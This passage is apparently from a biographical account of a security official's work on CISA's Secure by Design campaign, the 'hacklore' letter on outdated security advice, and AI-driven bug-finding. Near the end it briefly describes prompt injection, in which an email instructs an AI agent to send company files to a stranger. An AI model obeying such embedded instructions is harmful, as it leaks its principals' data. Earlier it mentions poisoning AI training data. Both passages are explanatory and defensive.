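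Lord and colleagues compared them with CWE's 2023 list of 15 weaknesses that had appeared in every annual Top 25 since 2019. They found most of the 13 still there "in one form or another". A rough matching gives seven close pairs:

| Christey's example, 2007 | Stubborn weakness, 2023 | Rank in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overflowing a program's memory with a long string of "A"s | Out-of-bounds write | 1 |
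| Planting a script in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run | Cross-site scripting | 2 |
| Typing a quotation mark to alter a database command | SQL injection | 3 |
| Typing "../.." to reach files outside the permitted folder | Path traversal | 8 |
| Setting a cookie to "authenticated=1" to skip the login | Improper authentication | 13 |
| Supplying a size that the program doesn't check before reserving memory | Integer overflow | 14 |
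| Using a password written into the product's code | Hard-coded credentials | 18 |

The other six, including homemade encryption and critical files that anyone can change, have no such close match. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly later counted ten of the 13 in the full Top 25 for 2024.

The comparison is good evidence that the same types of error persist, but weaker evidence that manufacturers are as careless as they were in 2007. Christey's examples were crude versions of each error, and he allowed that a subtle version might be forgivable. A memory flaw that takes an expert months to find has the same CWE label as one that a string of "A"s reveals, and a Top 25 list has 25 entries however much software improves.

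Better records would help settle the matter, but many organisations that issue CVE entries leave out the CWE label. The agencies warned against treating a high CVE count as a bad sign, since a company that looks harder for flaws will report more of them.

### The Pledge

On 8 May 2024, at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, CISA announced that 68 companies had signed a voluntary pledge, as ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* reported. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers business software and cloud services. It leaves out consumer products and physical devices unless a company chooses to include them. Signers promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year:

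| Goal | What the company works towards | One way to show progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MFA | More customers using it | Publish usage figures by type of user |
| Default passwords | Fewer passwords that every copy of a product shares | Count the products that still have them |
| Classes of vulnerability | A significant reduction in at least one class | Analyse its own CVEs by CWE label |
| Security patches | More customers installing them | Publish the share of users on each version |
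| Vulnerability disclosure | A policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without legal threats | Publish the policy |
| CVEs | Prompt entries for serious flaws, with accurate CWE and product labels | Fill in the labels |
| Evidence of intrusions | Customers better able to find out what an intruder did | Publish how long it keeps logs |

The first signers included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with Lord's former employer Rapid7 and many other security companies. Progress was not on CISA's list. Easterly put the number of signers at more than 250 around the end of 2024, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* put it at about 300 in April 2025.

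Those figures are counts of promises. The evidence of results comes mainly from the companies themselves, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from only ten of them, though others may have published theirs elsewhere. Some of the changes are substantial. Snowflake, a data-storage company, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, Amazon Web Services extended its MFA requirements, and Microsoft began publishing CWE labels for its flaws. But nobody has shown how many of these changes the companies would have made anyway, or whether their customers suffered fewer break-ins as a result.

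### Promises, markets and liability

CISA does not enforce the Pledge or check whether companies keep it. Companies choose their own measures, and a company that makes no progress on a goal is only "encouraged" to explain why. The industry also influenced the text. The Cybersecurity Coalition, a trade group, worked with CISA after the initial release and was pleased that the agency took its feedback, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge*.

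CISA relied on publicity to make up for the lack of enforcement. If companies document their progress in public, customers can compare them and ask hard questions before buying. A bank or government department with its own experts could do this, but a small charity seems less likely to manage it, and the doctrine was meant above all to relieve small organisations.

An editor at the SANS Institute, a security training company, commented on the SQL injection alert in *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) and took such flaws as a sign that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design". Lord and colleagues argued that prevention is cheaper in the long run, because emergency fixes are expensive and pull developers off other work. That is probably true for some companies, but a manufacturer racing a competitor may not care much about the long run. CISA itself says customers bear much of the cost of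 bad software, so they would also get much of the savings from better software.

That is an argument for changing the incentives by law. Mitchell (2023) reported in *CISA chief Easterly spells out 'secure by design' doctrine* that Easterly's February 2023 speech called on the government to use its purchasing power and redefine liability. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* described the voluntary guidelines as a step towards making manufacturers liable for their products' vulnerabilities. Liability would also apply to companies that never sign pledges. The difficulty is deciding what counts as carelessness. A court could easily find an SQL injection flaw careless in 2023, but many other flaws would be much harder to judge.

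Congress passed no such law while Lord was at CISA. In February 2025, Dempsey (2025) argued for one in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, but acknowledged that most people would assume the idea had died with the Biden administration. That October, Cable was still calling for stronger market incentives and wanted more customers to press their vendors for safer products (Beard (2025), *Former CISA officials call for market incentives as next step*).

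### AI systems

In the October 2023 revision, the agencies wrote that all three principles apply to AI systems, although some practices might need to change. CISA had argued this more fully in an August blog post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical advisor, wrote the post; Lord was not a co-author.

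Lai and Spring argued that AI is a type of software and that its makers were neglecting ordinary security. For example, an attacker might craft an image that makes a security camera's AI overlook an object. But if the computer running the AI has a well-known flaw, the attacker can break in and change the result directly. Lai and Spring wanted developers to fix the ordinary flaws first, and accepted that some problems specific to AI would remain.

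The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, thought those problems needed more attention. Its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) called the principles a workable foundation for traditional software but said they did not fully cover AI. Thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and strip out its safeguards. Attackers might poison a defensive system's training data so that it misses intrusions, and criminals might use an AI system to attack other people's software.

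The theft of weights is the weakest of these objections, since much of the defence against it is ordinary security. Poisoned data is a stronger one, because the fault may not lie in code that a developer could replace, as they would replace a faulty query with a parameterised one. Misuse falls outside the first principle, since the victims may never have been the manufacturer's customers. The institute proposed licensing advanced systems and holding developers strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless. It also proposed building AI systems that carry a mathematical proof that they meet their specification. Somebody would still have to specify safe behaviour, which is much harder than specifying how a database should treat a name.

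### The departures

Cable left CISA in January 2025. On 21 April, Lord and Zabierek announced in separate LinkedIn posts that they were leaving too, MeriTalk reported. Lord called it a "difficult decision" and gave no reason. Cybersecurity Dive reported that both were taking the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer, but Nextgov/FCW wrote that neither had said whether they had accepted any of the exit offers open to staff.

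CISA was shrinking at the time. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, wanted a smaller agency, and according to SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*, it went on to lose more than a thousand staff and almost $500 million in funding. The week before Lord's announcement, a leaked MITRE memo indicated that CISA would stop paying for the CVE programme, without which nobody could track classes of defect across the industry. Within hours, CISA reversed course and extended the contract by about 11 months.

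Companies had also been urging CISA to scale back the campaign, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025). CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, thanked Lord and Zabierek and said the agency's approaches would "evolve" but its commitment to the principles would remain. In May she and Noem publicly supported continuing the campaign, but Friedman (2025), in *Secure by design remains of interest to cyber officials and lawmakers*, reported that the next steps were still unclear. Lord believed the movement had outgrown CISA and the federal government and would last without them. He said he would keep contributing to it after a short break.

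## Independent work and the arrival of AI bug-finding, 2025 to 2026

After a break of about three months, Lord joined the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, in July 2025 as senior vice president for digital security strategy. Zabierek took a similar post there. MeriTalk reported that they would start with a panel on the future of the CVE programme at BSides, a security conference in Las Vegas.

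His projects at IST are harder to trace. SC Media's *Secure By Design Is Better Than Secure By Myth*, a podcast page from early 2026, credits him with "major secure by design initiatives" there but names none. He still had the job in December 2025 but probably left during 2026, since by that November he and Zabierek had launched their own nonprofit and were describing an IST employee as an outside collaborator.

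### The hacklore letter

Lord's most visible project of 2025 was a personal campaign against "hacklore", separate from IST, according to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*. Hacklore is his word for security advice that people widely repeat although it is outdated or wrong. Friends who knew how much it annoyed him liked to send him examples. He told DeleteMe that after receiving another one that autumn, he asked a few people whether they would sign a letter. They all said yes, so he wrote it. He set a deadline of 24 November to get ahead of the bad advice that appears before Cyber Monday and the holidays, according to Briefly's *Ex-CISA officials, CISOs aim to stop the spread of hacklore*.

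The letter had 86 signers at launch, as Lyons reported in *Ex-CISA officials, CISOs dispel ‘hacklore,’ spread cybersecurity truths*. A later copy of *An Open Letter* (2025) has 102 names, including Lord's. Easterly, Cable and Zabierek signed, as did Stamos and the current security chiefs of Yahoo and the DNC. So did executives from 1Password and Dashlane, which sell password managers, and from the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys. The letter recommends both password managers and passkeys. Lord has warned reporters about security vendors' conflicts of interest, though the signers' interests don't make the letter's advice wrong.

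The signers want to retire six pieces of advice:

| Old advice | Why the signers reject it |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid public Wi-Fi | Encryption now protects traffic even on open networks |
| Never scan QR codes | The danger is a scam on the site that opens, not the scan |
| Never charge a device from a public USB port | Nobody has verified a case of "juice jacking", data theft through a charging port, against everyday users |
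| Turn off Bluetooth and NFC, the short-range radio used for phone payments | Attacks are extremely rare and usually need special equipment, closeness and an unpatched device |
| Clear cookies regularly | It adds little security, and sites have other ways to track people |
| Change passwords regularly | No evidence shows that it reduces crime, and people respond by choosing weaker passwords |

The signers instead recommend keeping important devices and apps updated, turning on MFA (preferably with passkeys), using strong passphrases, and letting a password manager create and store them. This advice is close to the checklist Lord's team wrote for the DNC.

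Lord thinks the old advice does harm. In his experience people will spend only a few minutes a year on security, so a warning about charging ports takes time away from turning on MFA. He thinks the warnings spread because people "mistake possibility for probability". Researchers demonstrated such an attack, called juice jacking, at a hacker conference in about 2011, and phone makers soon changed their products. Lord once traced a later report to a sheriff's department that had no cases and had only been trying to warn people.

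### Public Wi-Fi

In 2010, when Lord was at Twitter, a stranger in a café really could take over another customer's online account. Most sites encrypted only the login. After that, the browser sent the session cookie unencrypted with every request, so anyone on the same network could copy it. A Firefox add-on called Firesheep displayed other people's Facebook and Twitter sessions and let its user take one over with a click.

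Companies responded by moving all their traffic to HTTPS, which encrypts everything sent between the browser and the site, including the cookie. HTTPS also hinders a criminal who runs the hotspot and sends visitors to a copy of their bank's website. When a browser connects, the site must present a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. The site must also prove that it holds the matching secret key. The copy can't do both for the bank's real address, so the browser shows a warning. An eavesdropper can usually still see which sites people visit, but not their passwords or cookies.

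The move to HTTPS took years. Certificates used to cost $50 or $100, until the Let's Encrypt initiative began giving them away. Lord said that some sites were still not using HTTPS effectively five years earlier. In 2019, his DNC checklist had recommended a browser add-on for unencrypted sites, which was reasonable at the time.

### Changing passwords

Regular password changes were meant to limit how long a stolen password would work. If an employer requires a new password every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, and a phisher needs it for only a few seconds. An employee who has to replace `Autumn2025!` may well choose `Winter2026!`, which anyone who knows the old password can guess.

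Regular changes do little against a thief with a stolen database of hashes either. Take a thief who can test ten billion guesses a second, a plausible rate against a fast hash such as MD5:

| Password, chosen at random | Time to try every possibility |
| --- | --- |
| 8 lower-case letters | 21 seconds |
| 8 characters from the whole keyboard | 8 days |
| 4 words from a list of 7,776 | 4 days |
| 5 words from the same list | 90 years |
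| 16 lower-case letters | 138,000 years |

Changing passwords every 90 days is usually too late to protect the weak ones in this table and unnecessary for the strong ones. In 2013 Lord told Twitter's users to mix letters, numbers and symbols, but he now prefers length, and the figures show why. They also show a weakness in the letter's suggestion of "a short sentence of 4–5 words" as an easy way to reach a sufficient length. A thief who guesses whole words can quickly crack four random words, and a made-up sentence is even easier. A slow hash such as bcrypt would help a great deal, but users can't choose how a site stores their passwords.

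A routine password change can still lock out an intruder who has been reading an account for months. Changing the password at the first sign of theft locks them out sooner, and the signers object only to routine changes.

### Exceptions and objections

The letter is for everyday people and small businesses, and expressly excludes high-risk individuals. Lord's examples include human rights activists, reporters who cover national security and victims of abusive partners. He thinks most of them should start with the same basics but need further advice to fit their circumstances. He acknowledges the difficulty that some high-value targets don't believe they are targets. In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026), he criticised PC World for the opposite mistake of giving ordinary readers advice that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, had written for senior officials,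 activists and others at unusual risk.

Low Entropy's blog post *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* agrees with nearly all of the security advice but accuses the signers of "privacy nihilism". A QR code usually stays in one place, so scanning it reveals the visitor's location to the website. If many restaurants use the same company for their online menus, that company can build up a record of where someone eats, when, and how much they spend. Private browsing makes it harder to connect the visits. The blogger also disputes the implication that clearing cookies is pointless because sites can recognise a browser by its "fingerprint", the combination of its settings and features. Fingerprints do not identify everyone, and browser makers are making them less useful.

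When a reader asked Lord to recommend ad blockers, he answered that hacklore covers only the security of accounts and devices. He wrote that privacy and financial scams matter but are outside the project for now, and he referred readers to Consumer Reports. That is a fair reason to leave out QR-code tracking, but a weaker one for cookies, because the signers themselves brought up tracking when they told people not to bother clearing cookies.

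The limit on scams is also awkward, because criminals have put their own QR codes on parking meters to collect drivers' card details. Lord distinguishes delivering a scam from getting into an account or device, and the QR code only does the first. He is technically right, but the distinction may not matter much to a driver who has lost money.

### From users to products

The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had taken down its page on juice jacking, though nobody has shown that the letter was the reason. A month later, Lord found another FCC page, updated the day after the letter came out, with advice he had never seen before. Under this advice, travellers would try joining a public Wi-Fi network with the wrong password and treat the network as insecure if that worked.

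The newsletter had more than 500 subscribers in January 2026, 600 in February and 700 in March, when Lord was hoping for 1,000. That is a small audience for a campaign aimed at the general public, though some subscribers write security advice for others. Lord had told DeleteMe he would love to finish the job and close the site within a year, but in March he was still finding new examples.

The newsletters also connect hacklore to Secure by Design. In February a branch of the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, warned Americans not to file their taxes over public Wi-Fi. In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Hacklore, the Valentine’s Day Edition* (2026), Lord pointed out that the tax authority's website uses HTTPS. He wrote that if a site were still open to interception, its operator should fix it rather than ask millions of people to change their habits.

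The history of Wi-Fi supports him. People heard warnings for years, but companies stopped the Firesheep attack by encrypting their sites. The letter's signers call on software manufacturers to publish plans for making products secure by design, protect outside researchers who report flaws, and issue complete CVE records, including for flaws they find themselves. By March, in The Hacklore Newsletter (2026), Lord was complaining that the phrase "human error" lets vendors avoid blame after a breach. He still asks users to install updates and manage their passwords because, as he told DeleteMe, "we are where we are today".

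He also suggested that reporters ask how often an attack happens, which product is vulnerable, and whether a CVE record exists before they repeat a warning. The last question is useful for alleged product flaws but would be a poor test of other threats, since phishing, which he considers one of the main dangers, usually has no CVE record.

### AI finds the old flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their products first. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a briefing for CISOs that month. According to SANS, its lead author, Gadi Evron, said the team had put it together in three days. No passage in the briefing is attributed to Lord, so it is evidence about the problem, not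 of his views.

The updated version, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), reports that Mythos produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser in a laboratory test, while an earlier Anthropic model produced two. The paper also says that the company AISLE found 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including a critical one dating from 1998. Maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, saw reports of flaws rise from two to ten a week. Many of the early reports described flaws that AI had made up, but by the spring the maintainers found that all the reports described real bugs.

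Lord set out his view of AI bug-finding on 9 November 2026, when he and Zabierek launched the Software Safety Institute (SSI). In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that the software industry rewards speed to market over customers' safety, and that customers bear the consequences. Many common defects have been familiar for decades, and better design could have prevented whole classes of them, as the two had argued at CISA. AI is now finding defects that have sat in products for years and "belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago". Experts have responded by telling customers to patch faster, harden their systems and use AI for defence. "None of that is wrong", Zabierek and Lord write, but customers can't keep up, so manufacturers should remove the problem at its source.

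The claim about incentives is old. Aspen Digital quotes a warning from a 1972 report that security is hard to add to a finished system, and a 2003 complaint from the security expert Bruce Schneier that bad security has "no real consequences". Aspen Digital also found data suggesting that defenders are finally making progress, so manufacturers can evidently improve under the present incentives, if slowly.

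There is good evidence that a manufacturer can make a class of defect less common. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever discussed results from Google's Android system, where engineers wrote new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages and put a boundary around the old code. Vulnerabilities fell significantly over time without a complete rewrite. But somebody still has to find and fix existing flaws, like the one that had been in OpenSSL's code since 1998, because that approach does not directly repair them.

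It is harder to establish whether AI mostly finds old defects of known classes. The OpenSSL flaw was old, and Mythos can combine several memory errors, a familiar class, into one attack. But Zabierek and Lord give no figures. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos, of which only three warranted CVE records. If most AI-found flaws never get a record, the public catalogues can't show which classes they belong to.

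### Who can keep up

The limits of patching provide the strongest support for SSI. The Cloud Security Alliance expected a flood of patches for flaws that AI had found, and warned that the usual ways of sorting them were built for dozens of critical flaws a month, not hundreds. Attackers now need only hours to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. They can also use AI to work out which flaw a patch repairs, which endangers every customer who hasn't installed it. Yet some companies wait before installing updates, in case an attacker has tampered with them.

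The flood is a problem for SSI's argument as well. Software makers have to fix each flaw before customers can install a patch, and the Cloud Security Alliance treated their ability to keep pace as an open question. Some of them maintain open-source projects that earn them little or nothing. Removing whole classes of defect would eventually save them work, but they would need time or money to do that while still fixing individual flaws.

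As of May 2026, though, the damage from exploited flaws had not grown in proportion to the attackers' speed. The Cloud Security Alliance pointed out that many of the most damaging recent incidents involved stolen logins, trickery or compromised suppliers rather than unknown flaws. Safer code would not have prevented all of those incidents.

AI also creates new kinds of failure. The Cloud Security Alliance warned about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, because they often have wide access to a company's systems and existing security controls don't cover them. It lists prompt injection among the risks. For example, a customer's email might contain an instruction to send company files to a stranger, and an agent reading the email might follow it. As in SQL injection, the attacker hides a command in what should be data. Developers can guard against SQL injection by sending commands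 and data to the database separately, but a language model reads both together as text, and developers have no equally dependable remedy for prompt injection yet.

None of this contradicts Zabierek and Lord, whose claim is about the defects AI finds, not those it introduces. But it does limit what their remedy can fix. Companies also use AI to write code, and the Cloud Security Alliance warned that they could ship more flaws by producing more code, even at the same defect rate. The launch post does not address AI-written code or agents.

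Lord does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When a reader suggested adding myths about AI to the hacklore campaign, he passed the question on to his subscribers.

### The institute's programme

SSI plans to measure the state of software security, change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise the public's expectations of software makers. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presented SSI as the next stage of the work that had persuaded hundreds of companies to sign the Pledge. Zabierek and Lord cite cars and aviation as industries that accepted responsibility for safety. Those industries changed partly because governments forced them to, and the founders have not yet said which laws they want for software.

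Their first podcast series, *The Bug We Let Live*, is about memory errors. They released the opening episode on 8 November, the 30th anniversary of "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", an article by a hacker known as Aleph One that explained how to exploit one such error. When a program runs a small routine, it stores in memory the location where it should continue afterwards. If the routine copies in more text than it has room for, the excess can overwrite that location, and an attacker who chooses the text carefully can make the program run his own instructions. Zabierek and Lord tracked down Aleph One for the series and also interviewed Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency.

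They have also joined Nick Leiserson of IST in advising the US standards agency NIST on its National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records. They argued that the main problem is that nobody is responsible for the quality of a record when it is created, rather than how many records the agency can process. They proposed four changes that would make software makers responsible. This would give the public better data on classes of defect, though a company that describes its own flaws has a reason to play them down. Processing capacity may also matter more than they allow, since the Cloud Security Alliance warned that the CVE system might not keep up with the rate at which AI finds flaws.

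SSI is a charity under US tax law and is seeking donations and partners that buy, build or study software. The launch post mentions no donors, no budget and no staff besides the two founders.
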